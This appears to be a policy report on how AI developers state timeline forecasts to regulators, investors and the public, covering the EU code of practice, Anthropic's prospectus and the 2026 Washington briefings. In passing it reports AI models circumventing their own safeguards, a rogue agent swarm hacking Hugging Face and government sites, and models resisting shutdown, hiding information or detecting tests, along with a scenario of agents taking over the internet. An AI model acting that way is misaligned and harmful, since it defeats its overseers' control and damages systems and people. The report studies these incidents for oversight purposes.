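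The warning in the prospectus was useful advance notice, but Anthropic wrote it for investors. American law penalizes companies that mislead people buying their shares, which may be why the warning was more direct than many that officials receive. A company that tells investors it is close to such a threshold should tell the relevant agencies at least as early and give them its estimate.

### Making goals and measurements usable

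OpenAI could make its second goal much easier to judge by fixing the test now. It might ask an outside group to choose 50 research projects that would each take a skilled person a month, keep them secret until March 2028, and count the automated researcher as successful if it finished 40 without help. OpenAI could then give its odds of passing, say 35%, and update them every quarter. Officials would be able to see if the system had failed only narrowly, or if OpenAI had changed the test along the way.

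Outside evaluators need to repeat the ratings behind Anthropic's index. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to have evaluators from several organizations work inside it with access similar to its employees'. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with them. These evaluators could have both people and another company's model re-rate a random sample of the records. If Claude put 26% of the work at AL4 and the outsiders put 15% there, an official would know roughly how far to discount the published figure.

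Outside evaluators have their own limits. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its staff also disagreed about the results. Officials should want to see such disagreements, which a single agreed number would hide.

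Some measures leave less room for judgment. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several measures, including capital's share of spending on AI research. If AI is replacing researchers, a company should spend relatively more on computing and less on salaries. Accountants can check this figure without deciding whether an AI "led" anything. But it would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company trained larger models, so it works best alongside measures of what AI does. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee the work as it accelerates, neither of which can be learned from a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

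CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". OpenAI wants a law requiring it and other developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Amodei goes further and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Once a law ties restrictions to a number, though, every developer will gain from a low one. Regulators could then rely on a self-rated index even less than they can now, so they should arrange outside ratings before any limit takes effect.

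Both companies could also keep a public record of what they got wrong. OpenAI would list each goal in its original wording, with the date, the odds it gave and an outsider's verdict on whether it was met. Anthropic would re-rate earlier months whenever it changed its method, and publish both the old and new series. Greenblatt's milestones for 2026 were useful partly because he wrote them down before the year began, and a company could do the same with much better information.

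Even with those improvements, officials would still need forecasts. A labour department deciding whether to pay for retraining in 2028 needs to know how likely AI is to replace large numbers of office workers by then. It can't work that out from the share of research that Claude led last August, and OpenAI's goals are of little help. But officials can use the measurements to check whether a forecast is still on course, and the goals to see whether the company is acting as though it believes the forecast.

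In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood against its scaling policy. That analysis could also include the company's odds that progress will reach three times the old rate within a year, and the month in which it expects Claude to lead half of the research.

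## Timeline estimates in the EU code of practice and in a Commission President's speech

Anthropic can choose whether to include odds in the analysis McCandlish promised, but in the European Union it and most of its American rivals have agreed to tell a regulator when they expect their models to become more dangerous. They agreed to this by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. A speech seven weeks earlier by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had shown why officials might want such estimates in a standard form. She told a budget conference that AI would probably approach human reasoning the following year, and critics later traced the claim to the heads of three technology companies.

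### What a signatory has to estimate

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) bases the duty on risk tiers, levels of dangerous capability that each company defines for itself. A company needs tiers for at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of AI. The tiers must be measurable, and each danger must have at least one tier that the company's model has not reached.

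For each danger, the company identifies the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached, then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds that tier. The word "have" seems to cover models that the company uses internally and never sells.

Suppose a company defines three tiers of hacking capability and its best model has reached the lowest. The company must estimate when it will have a model beyond that tier, but it does not have to estimate a date for the highest tier until one of its models reaches the middle one. The regulator therefore only gets a forecast for the next tier, and the company decides how far apart the tiers are.

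Companies may express the estimate as a time range or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other developers. They must justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties, which is more than any developer did for its dates in the 2025 submissions to the White House.

In a 2025 post, the AI Futures blog welcomed the EU code's provision on timeline estimates as a requirement for quantitative forecasts and called it a big deal for European officials' awareness of AI progress. That reading is slightly generous, because a company could satisfy the wording by writing "one to four years" without telling officials whether it thought that range had a 50% or a 95% chance of containing the true date.

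METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies to adapt, would fix this. It has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the company's forecast. If a company filled them in with 4, 12 and 36 months, it would be giving a 10% chance of passing the tier within four months, a 50% chance within a year, and a 10% chance of taking more than three years. A government that needs two years to set up a testing programme could then see that the model would probably arrive first.

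### Who sees the estimates

The estimates go into the company's framework, the document that describes how it manages these dangers. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models, unredacted access to the framework and any update within five business days of approving them.

The company has to review the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. Timeline estimates can change a lot within a year, as Kokotajlo's revisions showed. The requirement for an earlier review should cover such changes, but the company decides when it has reason to conduct one.

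The public may learn much less, because a company has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can also remove sensitive commercial information. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, follows the code closely in places. Its sections on identifying, analysing and accepting risks include risk tiers and forecasts of general trends, but no date for reaching a tier.

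Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes "alert thresholds", which should warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Setting such a threshold requires a short-term forecast, but Google gives no dates when it describes the method. Either company may have given dates to the AI Office.

The EU code of practice provides that the AI Office will treat companies' submissions as confidential where the law requires it, and will understand statements about future developments as "subject to change". Treating estimates as subject to change probably makes them more honest, because a company that expected to be held to a date would choose a safer one. But confidentiality means that outside forecasters, who could spot a weak assumption, may never see the estimates.

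A joint forecast would be one way to tell the public more without revealing any company's plans. The signatories' taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, could produce one. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the taskforce met on 17 July 2026 and discussed monitoring models after release, as well as clauses that let a company take more risk because a competitor has deployed something unsafe. The summary does not mention timeline estimates.

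If the taskforce does attempt a joint forecast, it should publish the spread of answers as well as the average. If two companies expect to pass a tier in six months and two expect to take 24, the average is 15 months, which none of them believes. An official would learn more from seeing how much the companies disagree.

### A tier is not transformative AI

These estimates cover when a model may become dangerous in a particular way. A model could pass every tier for hacking and still be unable to do most office work. None of the four dangers is about jobs, so the estimates would be of little help to a labour ministry even if it could see them.

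The code's timeline estimates come closest to covering transformative AI under loss of control, where a company may define a tier for automating AI research. In METR's template, a model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles researchers' speed. METR drafted the template in August 2025. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had passed eight hours on METR's own tasks, which are tidier than realistic projects, so any company that had adopted this tier would soon have needed a higher one.

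A company could define its next tier as full automation of its own research. Its estimate of when it will reach that tier would then be fairly close to a forecast of transformative AI. Officials could reasonably ask for such an estimate now, since the code sets a minimum that companies are free to exceed.

When a company puts a new model on the market, the code also requires it to report to the AI Office how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI, and how the capabilities of later versions may differ. An official can check this description six months later. By contrast, the AI Incident Reporting Act proposed in America would cover only capabilities that a model had already shown.

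### Scoring the estimates

Companies might disagree with regulators about whether they had passed a tier. METR's template notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all added protections because their models might have reached the threshold for biological weapons. It would count similar models as having reached the tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicated otherwise. A company following the template could have reported passing the tier in 2025, then withdrawn the report in 2026 after the trial by Hong and colleagues. It would help if each company also wrote down which test result would show whether it had passed the tier.

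With clear tests, the AI Office could build a track record that officials have lacked so far. Suppose five developers each gave a median date for passing a risk tier for each of four dangers, and all 20 dates have now gone by. If the medians were well calibrated, the developers should have passed about 10 of the tiers by the dates they gave. If they had passed 17, they probably expected slower progress than occurred. If the 20 forecasts were independent, luck alone would produce 17 or more only about once in 800 times. They aren't independent, because one breakthrough could affect many of them, so the AI Office should treat the result as good evidence but not as proof.

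The code gives companies some reason to err toward later dates, a pressure they don't usually face. A company must say which protections it would need at each tier, and it must act if it can foresee that its risks will soon become unacceptable. An estimate of three months therefore creates more immediate work than an estimate of three years.

### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes the estimation duty. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Signing is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, so the AI Office may not get a comparable estimate from them.

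The AI Act itself is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their revenue for breaking it and, in very serious cases, keep their models off the European market. The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for companies that signed the code on whether they follow it. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

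The AI Office is thus in a fairly strong position to demand an estimate if a signatory omits one, or a justification if the signatory gives none. A forecast that turns out wrong is hardly a breach, since everyone has agreed that it may change. Evasive estimates are harder to deal with. A company could write "between three months and ten years", add a page of caveats, and argue that it had done what it promised. The AI Office's best response may be to invoke the rule that a framework must be state of the art. A post on the AI Futures blog expressed hope that this rule would let the EU hold every company to the best practice among them. If it does, a single developer that published percentiles could make it hard for the others to keep offering ranges.

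The same post predicted that Europe's influence would fade as companies neared AGI. They would sell fewer of their best models, because using them internally to speed up research would be worth more, and a fine of 3% of revenue would not deter a company that was barely seeking revenue. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public fits part of this prediction, though its reason was concern about hacking. The requirement to provide estimates should last longer than the requirement to report on individual models, because it applies as long as a company sells any covered model in Europe, and the estimates must take all the company's existing models into account. A company that left the European market would presumably have to provide neither. The post argued that the paperwork would still be useful, because the American government could ask for it in an emergency and the company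 would already have it written.

### "Already next year"

Von der Leyen made her claim on 20 May 2025 at the EU's annual budget conference. She said that when the current budget was negotiated, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around ...", but "Now we expect this to happen already next year." In the longer extract in Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*, she used the comparison to argue that the next budget would need to respond fast, because nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of its cycle.

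Von der Leyen had handled the subject much better 18 months earlier, at the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023), she admitted that she did not know how close we were to machines that could reason. She reported that some people said five years and others disagreed.

On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter from 73 scientists in Europe, Britain and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). The letter, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), says the Commission's disclosures, made after a lengthy process, showed that von der Leyen's new date relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The scientists called these "marketing statements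 driven by profit-motive and ideology". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that they asked her to retract the claim, examine companies' marketing carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reports that the letter had more than 200 signatures a week later. Besides the speech, Shrishak and Birhane also worried about the Commission's AI Continent plan, where they had found similar language. The plan described the next generation of frontier models as "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities", a phrase that leaves unclear who expected this.

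### How the estimate changed on the way

Amodei is the most likely of the three executives to have supplied the year, because he wrote in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Altman's Senate forecast extended to January 2029.

If the essay was the source, the speech left out nearly everything an official would need to judge the estimate. It changed "could" to "expect", the same change that Anthropic made in its own web post that March. The essay described a system with the abilities of a Nobel laureate, but the speech described one that would "approach human reasoning", which sets no threshold. The speech also attributed the estimate to "we" instead of to a chief executive with a stake in the matter, so a listener would naturally have assumed that the Commission had made its own assessment.

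This last change can also mislead investors. An investor who hears the same date from Anthropic and the Commission may count them as two independent sources, even though the Commission got the date from Anthropic. The National (2025) reported that the scientists feared such claims were feeding a speculative bubble, and a company seeking investment could certainly gain more from quoting the Commission's president than from quoting its own.

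The Commission President was also too quick to treat 2050 as an outdated estimate. A year after the speech, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel still gave 2050 as its median year for AGI, assuming AGI arrived this century.

The scientists were right about the sourcing, but parts of their letter go too far. They contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove when a technology will arrive. In November 2025, before the year in question had begun, they also called the claim inaccurate. The claim was worded so loosely that it is still hard to judge. By the autumn of 2026, a defender could point out that Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research, and a critic could reply that people were still supervising all of it.

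An executive's estimate can still be useful even if he has a stake in it. If the Commission had ignored all three executives, it would have lost information from people who knew what their next models could do. It needed a way to use the estimate without adopting it as its own.

### Keeping a record

Civil servants can do most of this with one page per forecast, which stays attached when the claim moves from a meeting note to a briefing and then to a speech. For Anthropic's March 2025 letter to the White House, it might look like this:

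| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who said it, and when | Anthropic, 6 March 2025 |
| Exact words | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| What the term means | Four properties, including Nobel-level intellect |
| Probability | None given; ask for one for each year to 2030 |
| Evidence | Research trends and an essay by the chief executive |
| Interests | Sells AI to governments; wants faster permits and tighter chip controls |
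| Independent check | None yet |
| Review date | January 2028 |

The empty entries show an official what to ask next. The review date also helps keep officials from dismissing a forecast too soon, as Sriram Krishnan did in Washington that August.

A speechwriter with such a page could have given von der Leyen something like this:

> The head of one AI company says that AI as capable as a Nobel laureate could exist as early as next year. He sells AI, and many experts think it will take decades, so our next budget has to work in either case.

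The Commission President wanted a flexible budget because the future was uncertain. Describing the wide disagreement among experts would have supported her case better than her confident prediction of one outcome.

Before a minister repeats a date, someone should also ask the company whether the wording is right and ask at least one forecaster with no commercial interest whether the date is plausible. Neither step takes more than a day or two. For claims about a model's present abilities, officials can also have a testing institute evaluate the model.

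The AI Office could now help the rest of the Commission with these checks. It probably can't share a company's confidential estimate with a speechwriter, but it can compare that estimate with what the company says in public. If a chief executive told investors that AI would take over his company's research by 2028, but the company's framework gave an even chance of passing the relevant tier only by 2031, the AI Office should ask which date the company was using to plan its safety work.

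## Private meetings and public warnings in 2026

Outsiders who want to compare what a company tells officials in Washington with what it tells everyone else have to rely mostly on press reports. They had a lot to compare in 2026, when Sam Altman met privately with officials and senators in the summer, Dario Amodei published an essay in September asking the industry to slow down, and Anthropic was preparing a prospectus for investors at about the same time.

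### Altman's meetings in June and July

*Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with his message, that Altman asked Congress in early June to reject proposals that would make companies get federal approval before releasing a model. He instead wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists who understood hacking, biological weapons and national security. Testing under President Trump's new executive order could last up to 30 days, and Altman wanted it to remain voluntary.

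A test shortly before release works best if most of the danger comes after release. If AI starts to automate its own research, much of the danger could come earlier, while a company is using the model internally. Altman had given OpenAI until March 2028 to build an automated AI researcher. Lawmakers therefore had good reason to ask him whether 30 days of testing would still be enough by then, but nobody has reported whether they did.

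On 21 July, Chris Lehane announced that Altman would return the following week to brief the administration and lawmakers on OpenAI's next models. The meetings would partly cover how the models would affect work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Lehane expected "really interesting capabilities" for "work and scaling work". The effect on work was the closest to transformative AI of the subjects OpenAI named in advance, but the description was too vague for a labour official to plan around.

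*What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a more detailed account from Axios. Altman planned to present a model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, and to promote teams of AI agents. The model had also repeatedly circumvented its own safeguards. Altman wanted quick approval, so officials would learn what the model could do from someone seeking their permission to sell it.

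Altman met Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno on 29 July and expected to meet Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He told reporters that he had discussed the Hugging Face hack "a little bit" but that it was not the focus (CNA, *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*). Warner's spokesperson would not disclose the agenda for the senator's meeting with Altman (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*).

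The public therefore knows roughly which subjects Altman raised in Washington, but not whether he gave any dates. He may have repeated his 2025 forecast of AGI by January 2029, told senators how likely OpenAI was to meet its March 2028 goal, or only given demonstrations. If he gave a date that turns out to be wrong, nobody outside the meetings will be able to tell.

Even Altman's public remarks on that visit led to conflicting accounts. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported legislation to slow AI development. According to The Free Press Journal, when a reporter asked whether he would discuss slowing down with the administration, he answered, "I wouldn't use the word deceleration", and spoke of a need to "pace" AI as models became more capable. These positions can be reconciled, but someone who read only one report would have a rather different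 idea of what OpenAI wanted from someone who read only the other. Senate staff working from their own notes of a private meeting could easily disagree at least as much.

The hack also shows that early briefings can understate a problem. Press reports in July described one or two rogue agents. By the end of September, after METR had investigated, Kokotajlo was telling the Senate that the swarm had numbered about a thousand. OpenAI may not have known this in July, and Altman admitted that there might be other hacked systems. An office that treated the July account as complete would have been preparing for a much smaller problem. A company that briefs officials early should update them when the facts change.

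Information also flowed from the government to developers. The Free Press Journal relayed a CNBC report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already seen the administration's proposed framework for evaluating advanced models. The administration later declined to publish the finished version.

### Amodei's warning in September

In January, Amodei had called for speedy action in an essay that Axios received before publication. His message was more urgent by September 12, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do.

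In the essay, Amodei worried that six to 12 months later, a similar swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him. The swarm would do this with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is hard to shut down. He thought it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

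This is more useful to an official than a date for powerful AI. Cybersecurity agencies already know what a botnet is, and the period Amodei named runs from March to September 2027, soon enough to affect current budgets. But "could be capable" gives no probability, and it describes a swarm's abilities rather than predicting its actions.

Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 40% chance that some company's agents would have this ability by September 2027, and a 10% chance that, if they did, a group of them would escape control and use it within the year. The chance of a takeover would then be 4%. An official who heard only the 40% might panic, while one who heard only the 4% might not realize that the ability itself was quite likely and that criminals might want it too. These percentages are invented, but Amodei could have given real ones in a sentence.

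News reports simplified the forecast further. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* kept the condition that this could happen without stronger safeguards. Six weeks later, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* dropped that condition and turned Amodei's worry about misaligned agents into a general warning about AI. It reported only his warning that within six to 12 months, AI could be capable of leading a swarm that could take over the internet.

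Later that month, Amodei and Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council. Amodei told it that "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone", according to The Straits Times. The appeal for cooperation is clear, but a diplomat would also need to know whether countries had one year or ten years to cooperate.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's draft prospectus was still confidential when Reuters read it in late September, about two weeks after the essay came out. Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing on 26 October.

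In its draft IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". It also warned that models might resist being shut down or conceal information, and called a model's awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, counted roughly 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main text, compared with about 38 of 277 pages for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. They thought few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology could cause human extinction.

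The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor guide to what it believes, because lawyers tend to list anything that might later lead to a lawsuit. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

The commentator thezvi read the public filing closely and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Wang and Soni. He found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated misaligned AI mostly as an ordinary business problem, and played down the danger considerably. Both assessments seem fair, because the warnings were extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with what some of Anthropic's staff were saying. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, had estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade.

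An investor would surely want to know whether the company agrees with him. Anthropic might reply that its staff disagree with one another and that it has no single estimate. It could still publish the spread of their estimates, which would be as useful to officials as to shareholders.

Investors probably got clearer information about the speed of research from the filing than the public did from the September essay. The filing warns that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is something the company measures. It also raises the possibility that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which fits Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down.

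Anthropic's public and investor messages differ most on slowing down. In the essay, Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace". In the draft, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue. It also told them that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases was "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development".

These statements don't strictly contradict each other. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and the only step he promised Anthropic would take alone was giving outside evaluators permanent access. thezvi read the filing the same way. But an official who read only the essay might have expected Anthropic to release fewer models, while an investor who read only the prospectus would have expected the releases to continue. The investor would have been closer to the truth, because Anthropic released a new Opus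 model ten days after the essay.

Spending plans are also evidence of what a company expects. Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). That is more than 110 times its 2025 revenue, and nearly eight years of revenue at the much higher rate that thezvi reported for the third quarter of 2026. The plan makes sense only if Anthropic expects its models to become far more valuable. It does not show when the company expects powerful AI, since strong demand for less powerful models might cover the spending.

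Investors also considered the warnings in light of their own concerns. Trevor Noren, an analyst at Sage Road Research, told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue was how misbehaving models would affect the company's ability to grow. Byron Deeter, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, played down the warnings on television, saying people were "just reacting to a draft". Anthropic kept the reference to existential risk in the published version.

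OpenAI's messages are much harder to compare. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June, the same month Altman was lobbying Congress, though he has since signalled that the listing won't go ahead. OpenAI had therefore presumably described its risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission while he was describing its models to lawmakers. Officials could compare the two accounts if someone in government had that job.

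### Kokotajlo's 50%

Daniel Kokotajlo's Senate testimony on 30 September was more precise than any of these public warnings from the companies. He gave a 50% chance that AI would carry out "the whole research process, not just the coding" at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. That estimate doesn't cover office work in general or superintelligence.

Kokotajlo also said that he and his team thought automated research "could happen any year now", but that the 50% was his personal guess. A company's chief executive could easily make the same distinction between personal and shared views. Doing so would have clarified whose views Anthropic's 2025 forecast represented, since it may have reflected those of only two of its founders.

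Kokotajlo spoke 27 months before the end of 2028. If the chance had been the same every month, a 50% total would mean about 2.5% a month, which adds up to roughly 7% by the end of 2026 and 32% by the end of 2027. An official deciding whether to finish a testing programme in 2027 or 2028 needs intermediate figures like these. Kokotajlo did not give any, though a senator could have asked for them, and he probably wouldn't have spread the chance so evenly.

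He told the senators that the date mattered because a company that automated its research might run swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people would go from managing AI workers to something like sitting on the board of a company staffed entirely by AI. He also expected misbehaviour to become harder to notice, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and they are getting better at hacking.

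Kokotajlo also suggested how to check whether the companies were slowing down. Recent estimates indicated that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of their computing power for AI research and development. He thought that cutting this to, say, 10% would significantly slow the automation of research. If the companies were slowing down, he argued, the trend lines for that automation would bend downwards.

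| Speaker | Audience | Claim about timing | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, July | Officials, in private | Unknown | Unknown |
| Amodei, June | Public | Powerful AI, if the scaling laws hold for a year or two longer | "Likely" |
| Amodei, September | Public | A swarm able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | None ("could") |
| Anthropic, prospectus | Investors | Research acceleration reaches the company's threshold "imminently" | None ("may") |
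| Hubinger, September | Public | AI could kill humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| Kokotajlo, 30 September | Senators, in public | AI does all AI research by the end of 2028 | About 50% |

These claims don't clearly contradict each other, mainly because each is about a different event. To check whether Anthropic tells everyone the same thing, someone would have to ask it for the odds of one event, such as fully automated research by the end of 2028, and compare the answer with what it tells investors and has told officials in private.

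### How Washington responded

Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's essay the day it came out or soon after, and the head of Google DeepMind did so within 48 hours. Altman wrote that slowing down had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, and he promised to admit independent evaluators too.

In July, President Trump told reporters, "We're looking at AI, we're looking at controls", though he didn't want restrictions that would leave America second to China. But within 72 hours of Amodei's essay, he was calling fear of AI a "hoax", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express. He also asked whether business leaders had ever before wanted rules that would ruin their own companies.

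That article points out that the economist George Stigler had answered the question about 50 years earlier, when he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A large developer might well welcome rules that cost its smaller rivals more. Officials therefore have good reason to be suspicious of the rules a company proposes, but they can't conclude from this that its forecast is wrong.

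On 29 September, Trump hosted 31 guests at a White House lunch, including Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The New Indian Express reported that Trump stressed self-regulation over government rules. He and several technology companies signed an accord that day, but it is voluntary, so an official can't use it to make a company hand over a forecast.

Congressional leaders disagreed about regulation. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, had said the day before, "We do not need a moratorium," and that heavy regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, said the meeting would be a failure without "real guardrails". Lawmakers from both parties had drafted bills, but the House was in recess until early November and senators were leaving to campaign, so Congress was almost certain to pass nothing before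 the midterm elections.

Amodei had expected something like this. In his June essay he compared political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. In September he argued that companies should agree on standards among themselves while legislation caught up, although some forms of coordination would be legal only with the government's help.

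He returned to the subject in November, in the essay's second part. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and "a first small step".

The mathematician Olle Häggström found the promise so small that he was nearly speechless. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop. He had read the September essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is more accurate.

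The arithmetic supports Häggström's view that the step is small. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude before AI reaches extreme levels of capability, and six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Anthropic would need 26 such waits to reach one year, and the real delay would be shorter because its older models could keep working on the research during each wait.

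A company that waits only two weeks may still fully believe its own warning. It may refuse to slow down much by itself because it fears its rivals would overtake it. The short wait is therefore better evidence of what the company thinks its rivals will do than of whether it believes the warning. Officials could ask Anthropic how long it would wait if OpenAI and Google waited too.

### Forecasts or incidents

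Much of the attention in Washington would probably have come without any forecast. Warner's office arranged its meeting with Altman days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had tried to access an Australian government site and then, the weekend before the White House lunch, that they had accessed the websites of three American federal agencies. The New Indian Express reported that such incidents had strengthened fears that AI would displace workers and upend society.

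Officials faced other pressures too. Voters were angry about electricity bills and water use near data centres. In July a model from the Chinese company Moonshot matched leading American ones and set off a fall in technology shares. Any of these pressures could have made an official more interested in AI that summer.

Officials' proposals may be a better guide to what they are responding to than how worried they sound. A rogue agent is a reason for stronger containment, better reporting and perhaps liability for the damage. A forecast that AI will soon do its own research supports different measures, such as limits on how fast companies automate that research. Some of the bills lawmakers had drafted by September would have required companies to disclose more about how their systems work and what safeguards they use, which looks more like a response to the incidents. The proposals to slow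 research came mainly from people who also expected it to speed up, such as Amodei and Kokotajlo.

This suggests that by the end of September the forecasts had changed what developers and researchers were asking for more than what Congress was considering. The evidence isn't conclusive, because disclosure is also easier to pass than a speed limit, and a lawmaker who believed Kokotajlo's 50% forecast might start with disclosure.

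The forecasts still affected how people understood the incidents. Without a forecast, an official could reasonably treat the Hugging Face attack as a serious security breach, fix the flaws and move on. Amodei and Kokotajlo both argued that it mattered mostly because much more capable agents might do the same thing within a year or two. The attack gave them evidence no forecast could have supplied, that agents could act far outside their permitted limits, but it could not show how soon the stronger agents would exist.

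Developers can use an incident to explain a forecast, as long as they don't present it as proof of the forecast date. If a thousand agents misbehaved in July 2026, that is good reason to worry about how companies supervise agents, but it is weak evidence of whether full automation of research is two years away or eight.

### Behind closed doors or in the open

The July meetings show why some private briefing is necessary. Altman was discussing models that OpenAI had not released, and the company was still finding out which systems its agents had broken into. Naming those systems before their owners had repaired them could have helped criminals. A senator on the Intelligence Committee may also be able to compare a company's account with classified information, which the senator can't do in front of reporters.

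Private conversation may also make it easier for an official to change his mind. A president who has publicly called a danger a hoax will suffer politically if he later decides that it is real. He might have reacted differently if he had seen the evidence in private first, though Trump's administration had received private briefings for months before he called the danger a hoax.

The public had one clear advantage in July because reporters could ask their own questions. One reporter got Altman to admit that OpenAI's agents might have hacked other systems. OpenAI had chosen the main subject of his private meetings beforehand, and a senator with only half an hour might never have asked about hacking.

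Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in his essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The company has even more freedom to leave things out of a private briefing, because nobody else can point out afterwards what was missing.

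One of the evaluators that both companies have promised to admit could read the slides before a private briefing and tell the officials if anything important was missing. This would work only if the evaluator had good access. Kokotajlo told senators that METR had been able to investigate only one of several rogue swarms and had six days on OpenAI's premises. He compared this to letting an inspector into Jurassic Park to look into one death while refusing to discuss the other escaped dinosaurs.

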